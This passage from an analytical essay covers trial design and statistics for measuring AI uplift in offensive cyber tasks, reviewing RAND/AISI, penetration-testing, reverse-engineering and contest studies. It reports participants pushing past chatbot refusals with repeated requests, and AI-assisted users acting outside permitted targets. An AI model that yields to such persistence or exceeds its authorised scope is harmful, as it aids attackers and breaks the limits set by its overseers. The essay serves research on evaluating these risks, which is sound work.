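| Drop the three pairs | 17 | 31.2 | 17 | 34.7 | −3.5 |

Dropping whole pairs removes almost none of the bias, even though it leaves 17 people in each arm, still matched on experience. The control arm loses the three struggling participants who quit, while the AI arm loses their partners, one of whom was struggling and two of whom were stronger. Dropping pairs would remove the bias here only if all three partners were also struggling, and matching on experience ensures that only if experience predicts who struggles.

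The remaining pairs are not necessarily pairs of always-stayers either. Both members stayed in the trial, but nobody knows whether the member assigned to AI would also have stayed without it.

A better approach is to keep all 20 pairs and consider every possible result for the incomplete ones. If, for example, the person with AI did better in 15 of the 17 complete pairs, the total across all 20 would be between 15 and 18. A two-sided sign test, which counts only who did better in each pair, gives P values from about 0.04 for a total of 15 to about 0.0004 for 18. In this case, the evidence that AI helped would hold even if the person with AI did worse in all three incomplete pairs.

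Yu and colleagues removed four whole pairs in one check, though not because of dropout. The four people with AI in those pairs took 87% of their arm's actions outside the permitted targets. In the remaining pairs, 11 of 16 people with AI still acted outside the targets, compared with 2 of 16 without it. Choosing whom to remove by their results is normally a serious problem, but here it works against the finding because it removes four people with AI who acted outside the targets and no control participants who did.

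### Why a total score mixes skill with persistence

A participant can raise a total score by finding more each hour or by working for more hours. AI can therefore raise the average score just by keeping people working longer, as in the earlier example where scores rose by 5 points a week in both arms.

In the penetration-testing trial, findings in the two most serious categories account for 78% of the difference in mean scores. People with AI therefore did not score higher just by collecting minor findings, but persistence can also lead to serious ones.

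An estimate of what would happen after a release should include the extra persistence. Comparing the arms after a fixed number of hours separates that persistence from skill. If researchers can't supervise everyone for the same number of hours, they could use screen recordings to find when each person made each discovery, then compare the two arms' scores at the two-hour mark, before many people have given up.

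Dividing each score by the time worked is a poor way to account for people who stop early. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 novices and 24 experts in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study's main measure was the points a person earned for understanding the program, divided by the time taken. Someone who earns two of the seven available points in half an hour and then stops has a rate of 4 points an hour, while someone who earns all seven in four hours has a rate of 1.75. If AI encouraged people to persist with the hard parts, it could lower their rate while improving their understanding.

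Basque and colleagues found that novices' rate roughly doubled with AI, while experts' barely changed. Time records for each point would show how much of the novices' gain came from working faster and how much from stopping at a different stage. Missing results seem to have been rare, since Doria and colleagues later used 96 graded write-ups from the study, two for each of the 48 participants.

### Other cyber studies

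A larger randomized trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from RAND, found much less uplift. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, some novices and some more technical, attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of questions. Half could use chatbots running leading AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

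On the easiest attack, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. An 18-point difference could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. With 40 novices in each arm, for example, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 20 points either way. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so the trial provided little evidence about uplift on them.

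The gains for novices were largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. The distinction matters because a determined attacker is already motivated and would benefit only from the skills, while a casual one might benefit from both. Asking participants after each question whether they expected to succeed could help distinguish the two explanations.

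Half of the AI arm encountered refusals, and 40% of them needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore estimates the effect of chatbots with some safeguards working, which may be smaller than the effect for someone who can bypass them. Aguirre and colleagues also found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this difference was not significant. This comparison includes only people who finished, so it has the same selection problem as the number of attempts needed in the Active Site trial.

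Contests provide larger samples than the trials but weaker evidence about cause. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a three-day competition in which Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (Help Net Security) reports that about 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. Many people enter online contests without making a serious attempt. If all the AI teams seriously tried, but about 350 of the roughly 520 human-only teams that completed nothing did not, there would be no difference among the teams that tried.

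Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied defensive work instead in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*. With AI advice, participants raised fewer false alarms about phishing (n = 34) and missed fewer intrusions (n = 24). People have less opportunity to give up during individual judgments like these than during an eight-hour attack.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Events reported | Implied estimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
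| Yu and colleagues | 40 people in 20 pairs | Coding agent or no language model | One person stopped on the AI's advice | Treatment policy effect on total score, if nobody is missing |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people | AI chatbots or no AI | Refusals; unfinished attacks | Treatment policy effect on completion, if everyone assigned is counted |
| Basque and colleagues | 48 people | Language model or none | Time taken to reach an answer | Effect on points per hour, which depends on when people stop |
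| Hack The Box contest | 1,078 teams | AI agents or none | Teams that completed nothing | No clear causal effect, because nobody assigned AI at random |

### When the agent can do the task alone

RAND's results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, including those that almost no participant had completed in eight hours, at a total cost of under $20. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process froze.

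More capable agents have since completed harder tests. AISI reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's most difficult network in December 2026. That network represents a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

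Once an agent can do most of a task, an assistance trial mainly measures whether people get the agent running. Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time, people without it succeed 5% of the time, and 60% of the AI arm start the agent and let it finish. If use is unrelated to ability, the effect of access is 54 percentage points (60% of 90), but the effect for someone sure to use the agent is 90 points. The gap between the two estimands now depends on whether people install and start a program, rather than on whether they persevere for weeks. Sperisen and colleagues expect this obstacle to shrink, partly because chatbots can help people install the agent.

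Dropout also becomes less important to the result. Someone who would have given up after three hours never reaches that point if the agent finishes in one, so most quitting will occur in the control arm. Suppose 95% of the AI arm succeed, with no missing results, while 5% of the control arm succeed and 40% leave with unknown results. Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful, but here they show an uplift of at least 50 points, even if everyone who left the control arm would have succeeded.

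Agents also change the threat model. When an attack takes weeks of frustrating work, it makes sense to worry mainly about determined people. If an agent reduces that work to an hour of light supervision, impatient people can succeed as well, and there are probably many more of them. An estimand confined to always-stayers would leave out the people whose chances of success the agent changes most.

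It is uncertain whether people still add much to an agent. In the penetration-testing trial, the agent alone scored 76, more than the average person using it, but it found nothing inside the internal network, where 13 of the 20 people with AI succeeded. Yu and colleagues conclude that going deeper remains difficult without human involvement. But they ran the agent alone only once. If it had the same 65% chance of getting inside as the people using it, it would have failed in about one run in three. Three failures in three independent runs would have been much stronger evidence, because under the same assumption that would happen only about 4% of the time.

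Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that people who tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models in real environments found that directing them may still take considerable expertise. Unlike RAND's challenges, real targets may also have defenders who notice an attack and respond. On narrower tasks, people may already contribute little. Doria and colleagues ran nine models five times each on the two reverse-engineering tasks from the 48-person study. On both tasks, three of the models working alone came within one point of the best human analysts or beat them.

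A trial can measure the human contribution directly by adding repeated runs of the agent alone to the usual two arms. Comparing people with AI to people without it gives the uplift, and comparing people with AI to the agent alone gives the human contribution. Each run needs a fresh copy of the target. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind. This interference between runs would make the later model look more capable than it was.
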